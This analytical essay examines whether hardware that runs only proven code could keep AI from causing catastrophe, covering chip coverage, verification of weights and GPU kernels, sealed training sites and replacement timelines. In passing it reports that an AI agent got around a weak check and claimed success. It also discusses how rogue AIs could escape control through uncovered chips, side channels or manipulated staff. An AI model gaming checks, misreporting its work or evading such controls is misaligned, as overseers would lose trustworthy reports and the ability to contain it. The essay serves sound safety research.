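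Pooling therefore weakens any plan that leaves out machines on the grounds that each is too small to be dangerous alone. This is why Premise 1 refers to groups of machines. The inefficiency of pooling lowers the required coverage a little. If pooled chips work at half efficiency, 20,000 of them do the work of 10,000, and the required coverage drops from 99.95% to 99.9%.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a broader objection from a critic named Mueller, who sees no real difference between computing for AI and any other work that many connected computers share. In his view, nobody could regulate AI as a whole without complete power over the connected computers of the entire world, which he considers unrealistic at best. His objection doesn't rule out every control on AI chips, since limiting large sites can still make dangerous work slower and more expensive. It is much stronger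 against a guarantee, which has to account for small machines too.

### What partial coverage is worth

Goldhaber and Omohundro expect even partial adoption to help. A growing "formally safe zone" would make takeover harder for AIs in general, because it would leave human attackers and rogue AIs fewer weaknesses to exploit. In their hopeful scenario, AI first rewrites the world's software with proofs and designs secure chips, and only later do GPUs change to run only constrained models, so the world would be only partly protected in the meantime. One commenter on their essay, a supporter of guaranteed safe AI, called his view of it largely "swiss cheesey", meaning that several imperfect layers together can stop what each would miss.

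The benefit of partial coverage depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose each uncovered dangerous system has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, perhaps through an accident. With n such systems, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If each system needs 10,000 chips and none of the 20 million chips is covered, there can be up to 2,000 systems, and the yearly risk can reach about 86%. At 99% coverage, there can be at most 20 systems, and the risk is at most about 2%. In this case, partial coverage greatly reduces the risk but doesn't guarantee safety.

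If a system needs only 100 chips, 99% coverage leaves enough uncovered chips for 2,000 systems, and the yearly risk is back at 86%. The benefit also shrinks if the danger comes from a determined attacker who needs only one system. Any of the 20 remaining systems might be enough for such an attacker, so removing the other 1,980 would make little difference unless it made the last 20 harder to obtain.

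Tegmark and Omohundro assume this kind of attacker, so it is hard for them to take much comfort from covering 99% of processors. Yet their plan to start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories makes sense only if incomplete protection is valuable. The two positions are compatible if the early work protects the attacker's targets, because a secure launch control system is useful even while other machines remain uncovered.

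Partial coverage could also give defenders far more computing power than attackers. If 99% of computing power ran trustworthy AI, defenders would have 99 times as much as any attackers, and could use it to repair software, search for intruders and develop vaccines. But their AI could do only what somebody had proved safe. In the discussion of the 2024 essay, one critic predicted that requiring such proofs for every potentially dangerous application would be "cripplingly uncompetitive". If so, the advantage in useful work would be much smaller than 99 to 1, and owners would have a strong reason to keep some machines outside the system. Even a large advantage might not be enough where attack is much easier than defence.

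### What "unconditional" can mean

If the trusted base is correct, a covered machine blocks a forbidden program no matter how intelligent the program is, what its goals are, or who wrote it. The guarantee does not extend to the whole world, because it does not apply to an AI on an uncovered machine.

A weaker theorem might allow for some uncovered computers. Tegmark and Omohundro ask researchers to design networks of secure devices that provably withstand a specified level of attack. They take the idea from John von Neumann, who studied how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. His parts failed at random, but an attacker chooses what to attack, so the theorem would have to hold for the worst possible choice. It might guarantee that the world is safe as long as fewer than T uncovered chips exist, but someone would still have to establish how many there are.

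Suppose experts estimate a 5% chance that coverage is incomplete, a 2% chance that somebody builds new machines outside the system, a 1% chance that the trusted base contains an error, and a 2% chance that the rule misses a path to catastrophe. The chance that at least one of the guarantee's premises is false is then at most the sum, 10%, whether or not the failures are related. The chance of a catastrophe would be lower, since a false premise removes the guarantee without making disaster certain. If better proofs removed every error in the trusted base, the upper bound would fall only to 9%.

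A regulator might want the total risk below 1 in 10,000, the yearly figure Tegmark cited for nuclear meltdowns. Inspectors would then have to be more than 99.99% sure that nobody had hidden enough chips for one dangerous system, even if the other three premises were certain. A verified launch-control system does not need that assurance, because its theorem holds even against attackers who use machines outside the scheme.

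## Whether today's AI could run on hardware that demands proofs

Owners would be more willing to give up their old computers if the new ones could do the same work. Whether the new ones could run today's AI depends on the rule that programs must be proved to satisfy. If the rule covers only things like memory use, today's models could keep running once engineers had proved the software around them safe. If the rule forbids serious harm, no leading model could run, because nobody has proved that any of them satisfies such a rule. Tegmark and Omohundro want rules about harm, so their hardware would shut down the most capable AI until something provable could replace it.

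### Why a proof about the code does not cover the weights

A neural network consists largely of matrix multiplications, and its weights are the entries of the matrices. A tiny example has two inputs and two outputs. Let x₁ be 1 if a user's request is harmless and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if the request is dangerous and 0 otherwise. The program computes one score for answering and one for refusing, then does whichever scores higher:

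- Answer: y₁ = w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂
- Refuse: y₂ = w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂

Here are two possible sets of weights:

| | w₁₁, w₁₂ | w₂₁, w₂₂ | Harmless request | Dangerous request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Scores 1 and 0: answers | Scores 0 and 1: refuses |
| Model B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | Scores 1 and 0: answers | Scores 1 and 0: answers |

Suppose an engineer proves that the program computes both sums correctly for all weights and inputs. The program and its proof are the same for Models A and B, so a chip that checked only this proof would run either one.

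A proof of safety has to take the weights into account. That is easy in this example, because the model refuses every dangerous request exactly when w₂₂ is greater than w₁₂. Model A meets this condition, with w₂₂ = 1 and w₁₂ = 0, but Model B does not, with w₂₂ = 0 and w₁₂ = 1.

A language model is much harder to verify. Its input is text, with no x₂ to mark the dangerous requests, so somebody would first have to define "dangerous" formally. The proof would also have to cover 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible requests if each request contains 1,000 word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves describe the workings of language models as "far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification".

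Researchers have made the most progress on proofs about image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. They usually prove that a particular picture's label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. This shows that some kinds of tampering with that picture won't change its label, but it does not show that the label was right.

Proofs about transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have covered only toy examples. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of very small transformers at a simple task. The computation their proofs required grew almost as fast as the cube of the model's width, so doubling the width multiplied the work by nearly eight. Even if this method took little computation, it would prove only how often a model gets a well-defined task right, not that the model will never help anyone build a weapon.

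### Four rules the hardware could enforce

Regulators could deal with the weights in four ways:

| What the hardware demands | What the check would establish | Could today's leading models run? |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the surrounding code only | The program runs the network correctly and stays within its permissions | Yes, once engineers had proved the code |
| Weights from an approved list | The weights are identical to an approved file | Yes, if regulators approved them |
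| A proof for each action | Every action that passes the gate obeys a specification | Yes, but they could act only where a specification exists |
| Ordinary verified code in place of the network | The whole program obeys a specification | No |

They could also combine these. A gate, for example, is useless if the surrounding code lets the network send commands around it.

### Verified code around an unproven network

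Proving only the code around a neural network would disrupt AI least. The hardest part of that code to prove is probably the GPU kernels, small programs that do the network's arithmetic on the chip and are unrelated to an operating system's kernel. AI systems now write many of these, and *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) cites evidence that such kernels can pass a fixed set of tests but fail on other inputs.

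Methods for proving GPU kernels correct have improved quickly. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, November 2025) presented the first tool that proves two GPU kernels equivalent. It handles matrix multiplication and several kinds of attention, the operation a language model uses to relate different parts of a text. *ProofWright* (2025) automated proofs for AI-written kernels, which took about three minutes each. However, it relied on a language model to translate the kernel into the language of the proof, and a mistranslation could produce a valid proof about the wrong program.

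Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, avoid this weakness by fixing the translation in advance:

1. Before any kernel arrives, people define what each GPU operation does in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs.
2. A fixed translator uses these definitions to turn the kernel into a Lean description.
3. Lean checks that the kernel has no data race, a fault in which threads running at the same time use the same memory in an unpredictable order.
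4. An AI agent divides the description into segments and proves that together they are equivalent to the whole.
5. Agents prove that each segment computes the same thing as the matching part of a reference program.

Zhang and colleagues picked ten kernels at random from popular open-source software for running language models. LARK verified nine of them and found a previously unknown data race in the tenth. This is strong evidence that proofs can already improve the code that runs today's AI.

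The proofs have two important gaps. First, they treat numbers as exact, but GPUs round them. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so a program could add 1 a thousand times and still have 2,048. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* does cover floating-point arithmetic. Second, LARK assumes unlimited memory, so a kernel could pass LARK and still write outside its allotted space, breaking a rule as simple as the one in the array example.

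In *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness*, Koska, Koska and Koska (2026) proved larger building blocks correct, including a simple version of FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention. They also proved correct a small "mixture of experts" layer, which sends each piece of its input to one of two smaller networks. They wrote the code by hand and needed 34,034 lines of proof for 454 instructions, or about 75 per instruction. Their proofs treat numbers as exact.

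Koska and colleagues' theorems hold for whatever matrices the code receives, so engineers could reuse them for any model built from the same parts, but the theorems are also equally true of Model A and Model B.

### A list of approved weights

The hardware could also compute a hash of the weights and refuse to run them unless the hash appears on an approved list. This check is fast and works for a network of any size, but it doesn't prove anything about how the network behaves. The regulator would have to use tests to decide which models to approve, and Tegmark and Omohundro reject tests as a guarantee. In the small example, a regulator who tried only harmless requests would approve Model B.

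If a company adapted an approved model to its own documents, or rounded the weights to save memory, the modified model would have a new hash and need new approval. Regulators could delegate some of these decisions, but each delegation would increase the number of people who could let a dangerous model through.

The chip would also need a way to distinguish a neural network's weights from other data, such as a table of weather measurements, since both are just numbers. If an approved program can multiply any large matrices its owner supplies, the owner may be able to use it to run a network that is not on the list. The rule would therefore have to restrict the data that ordinary scientific programs accept, or require proofs that these programs cannot be used this way.

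### A proof for each action

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that even an AI nobody understands could supply proofs that the actions it recommends are safe. A gate would check these proofs, like the verifier in Ammann's approach, while the network itself stayed unproven. Even Model B could run this way, because the gate would block any dangerous answers that the specification covered.

*PerMIT* (2026), part of some early work on gates for AI agents, deals with an agent that has a lasting memory and may read text in which an attacker has planted instructions. It gives a machine-checked proof that, roughly, changing this text cannot change the agent's protected actions. The proof covers a single user, and the version for many users has no machine-checked proof yet. The theorem also does not show that the actions are safe. If the user authorised something harmful, the gate would let it through.

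The specification for a robot arm might be a set of positions it must never enter. One general theorem could then cover millions of movements, and the gate would need only a quick calculation for each. Chatbots have no such specification, as Ammann accepts, so the gate would have to either block most conversation or let it pass unproven.

### Replacing the network with ordinary code

Tegmark and Omohundro expect ordinary programs to replace powerful neural networks, and they describe two ways to produce these programs. A language model could write the program directly, or a second AI could study a trained network and extract the algorithm the network had learned.

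Tegmark described a small demonstration of extraction in his 2023 talk. His group trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, to add binary numbers. An automatic method then extracted the network's algorithm as Python code. The group put this code into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those the network was never trained on.

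The usual algorithm for addition shows why such a proof can be short. At each position, the program adds two digits and the carry, writes down one digit and passes on a new carry. After k positions, this statement is always true:

(the result so far) + (the carry) × 2ᵏ = the sum of the two numbers formed by the first k digits.

The statement holds at the start, when everything is zero, and each step preserves it. The network itself has no such obvious statement to prove, because it spreads the same information over many weights.

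The experiment shows that extraction is possible, but addition has a simple algorithm and an exact specification, while a language model's ability to write a persuasive letter may have neither. Tegmark replied in part that most of a large model's weights store facts, so researchers could move the facts into a database and prove things about the much smaller part that contains algorithms. That would make the proofs easier, but a proof that a program looks up facts correctly does not cover the facts themselves, some of which might explain how to make a weapon.

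Tegmark and Omohundro also warn that developers might have to build AGI before the method for making it safe is available. People are the only species that can turn much of what they know into explicit instructions, so an AI might need to be about as intelligent as a person to do the same.

*Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build verified software, shows one way the replacement code could be slower than Tegmark and Omohundro expect. One task was to assign workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference program used the Hungarian algorithm, which is fast but took 409 lines and was hard to reason about. Some agents replaced it with a 164-line program that tries every possible assignment. For 20 workers there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, whereas the Hungarian algorithm needs on the order of 20³, or 8,000, basic steps. The slow program still gives the correct answer,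 so it would meet a specification that covers only the answer. To rule it out, people would also have to specify a limit on running time, and the AI would have to prove that its program stays within that limit.

### Training means running an unproven network

Extraction requires a network that has already been trained. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, pointed out that training a new network involves running it before anyone has proved it safe. He at first concluded that the 2023 plan would make it impossible to train new AI on powerful GPUs.

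During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights. A proof about the initial weights stops applying after the first adjustment. Training could gradually turn Model A into Model B by raising w₁₂ from 0 to 1 while lowering w₂₂ from 1 to 0. If both moved at the same rate, the model would stop refusing dangerous requests at the halfway point.

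McCluskey suggested that the training program could carry a proof that information about the network can leave only through the process that checks the network's safety. The hardware would then need no exemption for training, because the training program would be proven to keep the network sealed in. He said that building such a system was beyond his expertise, but he would not bet against a much more advanced AI managing it.

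At a sealed site, a network would learn from training data sent in, and an automated tool would extract a program from the network and look for a proof that the program meets its specification. Only the program and its proof would leave the site. Every computer outside would check the proof before running the program, so a harmful program could not run there if the specification excluded the harm. The main weaknesses would be that the network might leak information through its power use or timing, and that the people who maintain the site would be targets for manipulation.

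McCluskey also noted a drawback that the 2023 paper plays down. If the tool failed to find a proof, developers could not take the network out and test it to learn why. They would have only the limited reports the site could safely release, which would slow research considerably.

Governments could instead let a few guarded sites train networks on ordinary hardware. This would be much easier to build, but it would leave some of the world's most powerful computers outside the guarantee. Safety would then depend on guards and inspectors, as it does in proposals for supervising large sites.

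Stopping all new training would not avoid the problem either, because existing language models are also unproven networks. They could write verified programs directly, but they would need the same confinement whenever they ran.

### How quickly AI is learning to write proofs

All the options except the approved list depend on finding a great many proofs, and AI has become much better at this. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested nine language models on writing both a program and its proof from a formal specification. Each model usually had five attempts at a task and received the proof checker's error messages after a failure.

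| Language | Tasks that at least one model solved | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 44% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% |

Most of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. In a sample of the successes that the researchers inspected, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals, so the proofs, though valid, did not always prove what people had intended.

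Bursuc and colleagues also report results on an older set of 782 Dafny programs, where the AI had only to supply what Dafny needed to verify an existing program. The best single model verified 68% of them in June 2024 and 89% about a year later, a large improvement. The paper reports the rise as 68% to 96%, but the 96% counts every program that at least one of the newer models verified, so 89% is the fairer comparison.

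AI models from 2026 can write far longer proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove statements about the compiled code of 123 widely used open-source libraries, as described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a library many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned each test into a statement about every input below a certain size, and Claude proved it.

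According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 test programs finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines, which is about 750,000 per test program.

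For comparison, seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a proof of correctness, took 20 person-years. It has 8,700 lines of C code and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes, while the library proofs mainly rule out crashes. The library proofs also assume a single-threaded program on a modelled RISC-V processor, and most people use these libraries on other kinds of chip. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) described what he believed was the first published proof to cover a complete run of an ordinary Linux program on x86, which is much more common than RISC-V. That proof assumes one specific processor.

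The most ambitious of these proofs concerns Signal, a protocol for encrypted messages. In November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues proved in *AlphaProof Code* that the machine code of Signal's main library keeps messages secret and authenticates the people exchanging them. The theorem covers these security properties as well as the absence of crashes. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust.

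Cryptographers can state precisely what an attacker on a network may do and what must stay secret, but nobody has an equally precise statement of what a general-purpose AI must never do. Writing proofs faster does not provide one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty shifts to specifications and models.

Mistakes in specifications are common even in well-understood fields. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software and proved it correct, but some defects remained. A routine for deriving cryptographic keys had parts in the wrong order and still passed every check, because the specification did not rule out the mistake. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

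### Replacement or shutdown

An overnight switch to proof-checking hardware would stop most of the world's software, even if the hardware enforced only a simple memory rule, because very little software has a proof. A gradual replacement looks feasible. Much existing software could run, more slowly, inside a proven interpreter, and engineers could then prove the most important programs directly.

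The cost of verifying the software may be manageable. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) puts the cost of AI-written proofs at a few dollars per line of Rust code. At an assumed $3 a line, verifying a system with 10 million lines would cost $30 million, a small fraction of the price of a large AI data centre. Software with many interacting threads or vague requirements would probably cost more per line to verify than cryptographic software.

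Leading AI models could run on the new hardware only as long as the rule required no proofs about their weights. Governments could start with such a rule and tighten it as proofs improved, which fits Tegmark and Omohundro's idea of stricter specifications for greater risks. Until they tightened it, however, the hardware would run Model B as well as Model A, and putting a proof checker in every powerful computer would not rule out a catastrophic AI.

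If governments demanded proofs about harm from the start, general chatbots and most AI agents would have to stop. The programs extracted from networks so far are far from able to replace a language model. Some narrower uses, such as designing control software for a dam, could continue behind gates. McCluskey guessed that if insurers insisted on safety proofs for advanced GPUs, AI progress would pause for 1 to 10 years. He did not know whether the pause would end because someone found the proofs or because the rule became unenforceable.

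## How many existing processors there are and how long replacement would take

Any computer that accepts downloads can receive a verified program, but a new processor has to be manufactured and installed. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI through company accounts, customs records and other public data. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the five largest designers of AI accelerators had shipped about 20 million by late 2025.

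### The world's AI accelerators

Because some accelerators are many times faster than others, Epoch AI also measures the stock in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, so a recent Google TPU counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. This matches the number of chips only because the newer, faster chips happened to balance the older, slower ones.

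Epoch AI found that the AI computing power manufacturers add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth in total capacity at 2.6 times over a year. At that rate, the world would end 2026 with about 50 million H100-equivalents. Individual chips have become about 1.6 times faster each year, so the number of chips would have grown more slowly, to perhaps 30 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them. Their combined computing power equals that of 2 million H100s, a tenth of the world's total capacity nine months earlier.

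Nvidia designed about half of the AI chips shipped by late 2025, and its chips provided over 66% of the computing power. Google came second, followed by Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rented the computing power they used.

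This concentration makes it much easier to start, because those five companies could remove most of the old computing power by replacing all their chips, before anyone had to replace hardware in people's homes. But the other 29% came to almost 6 million H100-equivalents, enough for nearly 600 dangerous systems if each needed 10,000.

All these numbers are estimates, and most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. If the total were that uncertain, there could have been anywhere from about 13 million to 30 million chips in late 2025. The count covers only the five largest designers, begins in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the others, and does not subtract chips that have since been retired. It also includes chips as soon as they are delivered, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, it may be weeks or months before they are in use.

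Such estimates are accurate enough for planning factories but far too rough to prove that the replacement covers every processor. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The difference between those figures is enough for 130 systems of 10,000 chips. A replacement programme would therefore need a register that lists each chip by serial number.

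A replacement programme would need to count chips as well as computing power. According to Epoch AI data reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, partly because it relies on weaker chips. If the programme measured its progress only in computing power, it would leave many of those weaker chips until last.

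### Consumer GPUs and ordinary processors

Epoch AI's count excludes gaming GPUs, which are far more numerous than the chips it includes. Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, put sales of graphics cards for desktop computers at about 35 million in 2024. At that rate, five years of sales would total about 175 million cards, not counting GPUs built into laptops. The best of these cards can handle demanding AI work, but many are too slow or have too little memory.

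Ordinary processors are more numerous still. Manufacturers sell more than a billion smartphones and roughly 250 million personal computers a year, so several billion of these machines are in use. The size of the job therefore depends heavily on how the 2023 plan's phrase "sufficiently powerful hardware" is read. It could mean about 30 million accelerators, some 200 million chips including gaming cards, or several billion machines.

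The larger jobs would also compete with each other, because a government that wanted to replace everything would need the same few factories for all of it. The companies that make memory for AI chips also supply phones, cars and games consoles, and demand for AI chips pushed up prices in all these industries in 2025.

### How long an accelerator lasts

For Nvidia designs since the V100 of 2017, the median time between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. The chips then move to other work. Epoch AI thinks a chip's typical lifespan is probably three to six years, but calls the exact figures controversial.

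The companies that own the chips also disagree about how long they will be useful. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so fast. In the same month, Meta lengthened its own estimate to five and a half years. These are accounting assumptions about how long a machine will be worth keeping, and a machine can keep working long after its owner has written off its cost. Microsoft withdrew its cloud service based on Nvidia's P100 in 2023, about seven years after the chip's release.

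Some chips fail earlier. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 GPUs, and it traced about 59% of them to GPU problems. That is about 246 faults, an annual rate of about one for every ten GPUs. Some of those GPUs probably needed only a restart or a repair, so fewer than one in ten would have been lost for good each year.

A data centre that has run out of electricity gains a lot by replacing its oldest chips, because Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computing per watt as its A100 from 2020. But if chips are scarcer than electricity, even old ones are worth keeping, because running them costs little compared with the price of a new one. A chip that draws 1,000 watts uses about 17,500 kilowatt-hours a year, including cooling and other equipment, which double the figure. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $1,400 a year,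 while a new H100 cost $34,000 in 2022.

Owners can sell chips they no longer want. Epoch AI's figures track who acquired chips from the manufacturers, so they may not include later sales to small companies or private buyers. There does not seem to be a reliable public count of used accelerators. Buyers can make up for the age of the chips by using more of them. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in computing used for training came from using more chips and only about 27% from better ones.

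### Dilution is not removal

New chips can provide far more computing power than the old ones long before the old ones are gone. Suppose every new accelerator checks proofs from a certain day on, the world has 10 million old ones on that day, and 15% of the remaining old ones retire each year. After n years, 10 million × 0.85ⁿ are left. Suppose also that the world's computing power would otherwise keep growing 2.5 times a year.

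| Years after the change | Old chips left | Share of computing power on new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 million | 64% |
| 2 | 7.2 million | 88% |
| 3 | 6.1 million | 96% |
| 5 | 4.4 million | 99.5% |

After five years, 99.5% of the world's AI computing power would run only proven code, but almost half of the old chips would still work. After ten years, 2.0 million old chips would remain, however many new ones the factories had sold. It would take 42 years for the number to fall below 10,000.

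These figures depend heavily on the retirement rate. A rate of 15% corresponds to an average life of about six years. If the average were three years, 1.9 million of the 10 million chips would remain after five years and about 360,000 after ten, but it would still take over 20 years to get below 10,000. Real chips do not retire at a constant rate, and wear would probably destroy most of them sooner than this formula predicts. But a retired chip that still works could be used again. Under MIRI's draft treaty, even a broken chip counts as working until inspectors have certified its destruction, which is the safer rule.

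The number of chips to replace is also rising. It will depend on how many old chips exist when factories stop making them, which could be years away. If the number of chips kept growing by a factor of about 1.56 a year (2.5 divided by 1.6), the 20 million of late 2025 would become 185 million by the end of 2030. Factories may not be able to keep up that pace, but even half of it would leave far more chips to collect than there are now. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected memory supplies through 2027 to estimate that the hardware from two years of production could run tens to hundreds of millions of AI agents using today's best models, and none of that hardware will check proofs.

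### What engineers could do with old chips

Manufacturers could change how some of the old chips behave by issuing new firmware. Nvidia's recent GPUs accept only firmware signed by the company, so Nvidia could issue a version that requires a regularly renewed licence, blocks weights that aren't on an approved list, or limits how many chips can work together. Nvidia could update millions of chips remotely. Engineers could probably also add a simple proof checker to the software around the chip.

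However, new firmware works only on chips whose owners install it. An owner who disconnects the machine and keeps the old firmware can go on using the chip, though without future improvements. Firmware also cannot change the circuits, so it cannot add tamper sensors, repair a flaw in the wiring, or create a protected path to the instruction memory like the one in McMahan and colleagues' embedded processor. Relying on firmware would mean trusting the whole unverified chip and the manufacturer's signing key.

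Nvidia has already tried to stop its customers from using GPUs for one kind of computation. In 2021 it designed the driver and firmware of its RTX 3060 gaming card to halve the card's speed when they detected that it was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A few weeks later, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver without the limit. By May 2022 a mining company, without help from a superintelligence, was offering software that removed the limit from most of the affected cards.

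Enclosures around existing accelerators, like those proposed for flexHEG, offer better protection because they can react to physical attack. The labour looks manageable. Twenty million chips, at eight per server, would mean 2.5 million servers. If fitting and testing an enclosure took four hours of work per server, the job would take 10 million hours, or a year for about 5,000 people. At an assumed $2,000 per chip, the equipment would cost $40 billion. But nobody has yet mass-produced such an enclosure, and the guarantee would be no stronger than the connection between the old chip and the new enclosure.

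An enclosure could block programs that lack a valid proof, but manufacturers would need to make new chips to provide processors whose own circuits come with a proof. Safeguards inside the chip, such as Petrie's security blocks, would also require new chips.

### A deadline for old GPUs

Owners might hand over their old chips if these were about to become useless. One proposal on an online forum would give GPU owners a deadline to replace their cards. Manufacturers would first update existing GPUs with lists of forbidden and approved AI models. Owners would later return their cards for some money and buy new ones that run only approved models in isolation. After the deadline, manufacturers would remotely disable the remaining old GPUs, operating systems and AI software would stop working with them, and the police would collect them. According to the proposal, Nvidia would welcome this because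 replacing every GPU could double its business and it could charge AI companies a commission of 15 to 30%.

A critic in the same discussion objected that blocklists have been easy to evade, and that a chip cannot detect whether a matrix multiplication belongs to an AI system. The deadline could also be evaded, because a remote command cannot reach an offline GPU and an owner can keep an old operating system that does not enforce the ban. Only a chip that already needs regular permission to run, like one with Petrie's off-switch, stops without a command. Today's GPUs do not need such permission, so the deadline would mainly affect people who intended to comply.

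A deadline could still be useful. Most owners are companies with accountants, insurers and reputations, and they would not run banned equipment openly. But the ban would make the remaining chips scarcer, and perhaps more valuable to anyone who wanted one for forbidden work, so a buy-back would have to offer more than those buyers would pay.

### How fast four other technologies changed

Past changes in computing give some idea of how quickly a new standard spreads when somebody wants it to.

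| Change | Key dates | Share reached |
|---|---|---|
| Security chip for Windows 11 | Microsoft released Windows 11 in October 2021 | Just over half of Windows desktops ran it by mid-2025 |
| IPv6, a new system of internet addresses | First specification in December 1995, worldwide launch in June 2012 | Nearly half of Google's users by 2025 |
| Quantum-resistant encryption | First US standards in August 2024 | Over half of human web traffic through Cloudflare by late 2025 |
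| CHERI, processors that block many memory errors | Research from 2010, Arm prototype in January 2022 | Close to zero by 2025 |

Windows 11 officially requires a TPM 2.0, a security chip or equivalent feature that protects keys and checks how a computer starts. As in the hardware plan, one powerful organisation set a requirement that many existing machines could not meet. But Microsoft had required TPM 2.0 in most new Windows computers since 2016, so a large share of the world's machines already had it. When support for Windows 10 ended in October 2025, the old computers kept running. Their owners lost free routine updates, though Microsoft offered many of them another year of security fixes. A proof-checking rule would have to take the old machines out of use, and would start with no suitable ones in circulation.

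IPv6 was designed to replace an internet addressing system that was running out of addresses. It spread slowly because a network gained little by switching while everyone else still used the old system, and because engineers stretched the supply of old addresses. Nobody set a worldwide date for turning the old system off. Replacing AI accelerators would be easier in one respect, since five companies own most of them, while tens of thousands of separate networks make up the internet. But replacing any processor requires new hardware, which makes it harder than the many IPv6 upgrades that needed only new software or settings.

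The move to quantum-resistant cryptography shows how quickly a few large companies can act. Browser makers and Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's web traffic, used software updates to switch on the new method of agreeing secret keys for hundreds of millions of people. The change was easy because a browser that connected to an old server fell back on the old method. Proof-checking hardware cannot allow such a fallback, because a chip that accepts code without a proof offers no protection. The harder parts of the move have also gone more slowly. Websites still relied almost entirely on older digital signatures in 2025, and a draft plan from the US standards agency NIST would prohibit the vulnerable methods only after 2035, nearly two decades after the agency began looking for replacements.

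CHERI is the closest comparison in engineering terms because it changes the processor. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and SRI International attached limits to every pointer, the value a program uses to find something in memory, and the processor refuses any access outside those limits. Researchers also proved important security properties of the instruction set of Arm's CHERI prototype, which defines the rules the processor should follow, but the proof did not cover every transistor in the finished chip.

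CHERI checks memory accesses while a program runs, so software usually needs recompiling and some changes, but no proof. It has still taken over a decade to get from research to early commercial designs, mostly for small embedded devices. Nobody forced manufacturers to adopt it, and customers who could not see the benefit had little reason to pay for it. A law with strong support might get AI chips replaced much faster, but programmers would have to do far more work for a proof-checking GPU than for CHERI.

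In all four cases, the old technology kept working alongside the new. Universal replacement would require a government to collect nearly every old machine in the world, which no government did in any of these cases.

### A timeline from rules to disposal

A replacement programme has several stages, some of which can overlap. The ranges below combine published estimates with assumptions based on these past changes.

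| Stage | Evidence | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on rules | NIST took almost eight years from its call for proposals to its first quantum-resistant standards | 1 to 8 years |
| Research and a verified design | CHERI took about 12 years to reach Arm's prototype, with far fewer resources than AI companies have | 2 to 8 years, alongside the rules |
| Detailed design, fabrication, testing, factory output and installation | Petrie and Aarne's estimate for new chips to displace old ones at the frontier | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
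| Finding and destroying old chips | MIRI's draft allows 120 days to gather them; natural retirement takes decades | 1 to 5 years |

The total is 6.7 years in the fast case and 20.9 years in the slow case. A programme that began in January 2027 would finish between late 2033 and late 2047. The fast case requires governments to agree quickly, researchers to take no more than two years to solve the problems Tegmark and Omohundro list, and nearly everybody to give up their old chips within a year. Replacing gaming cards and ordinary computers would take longer.

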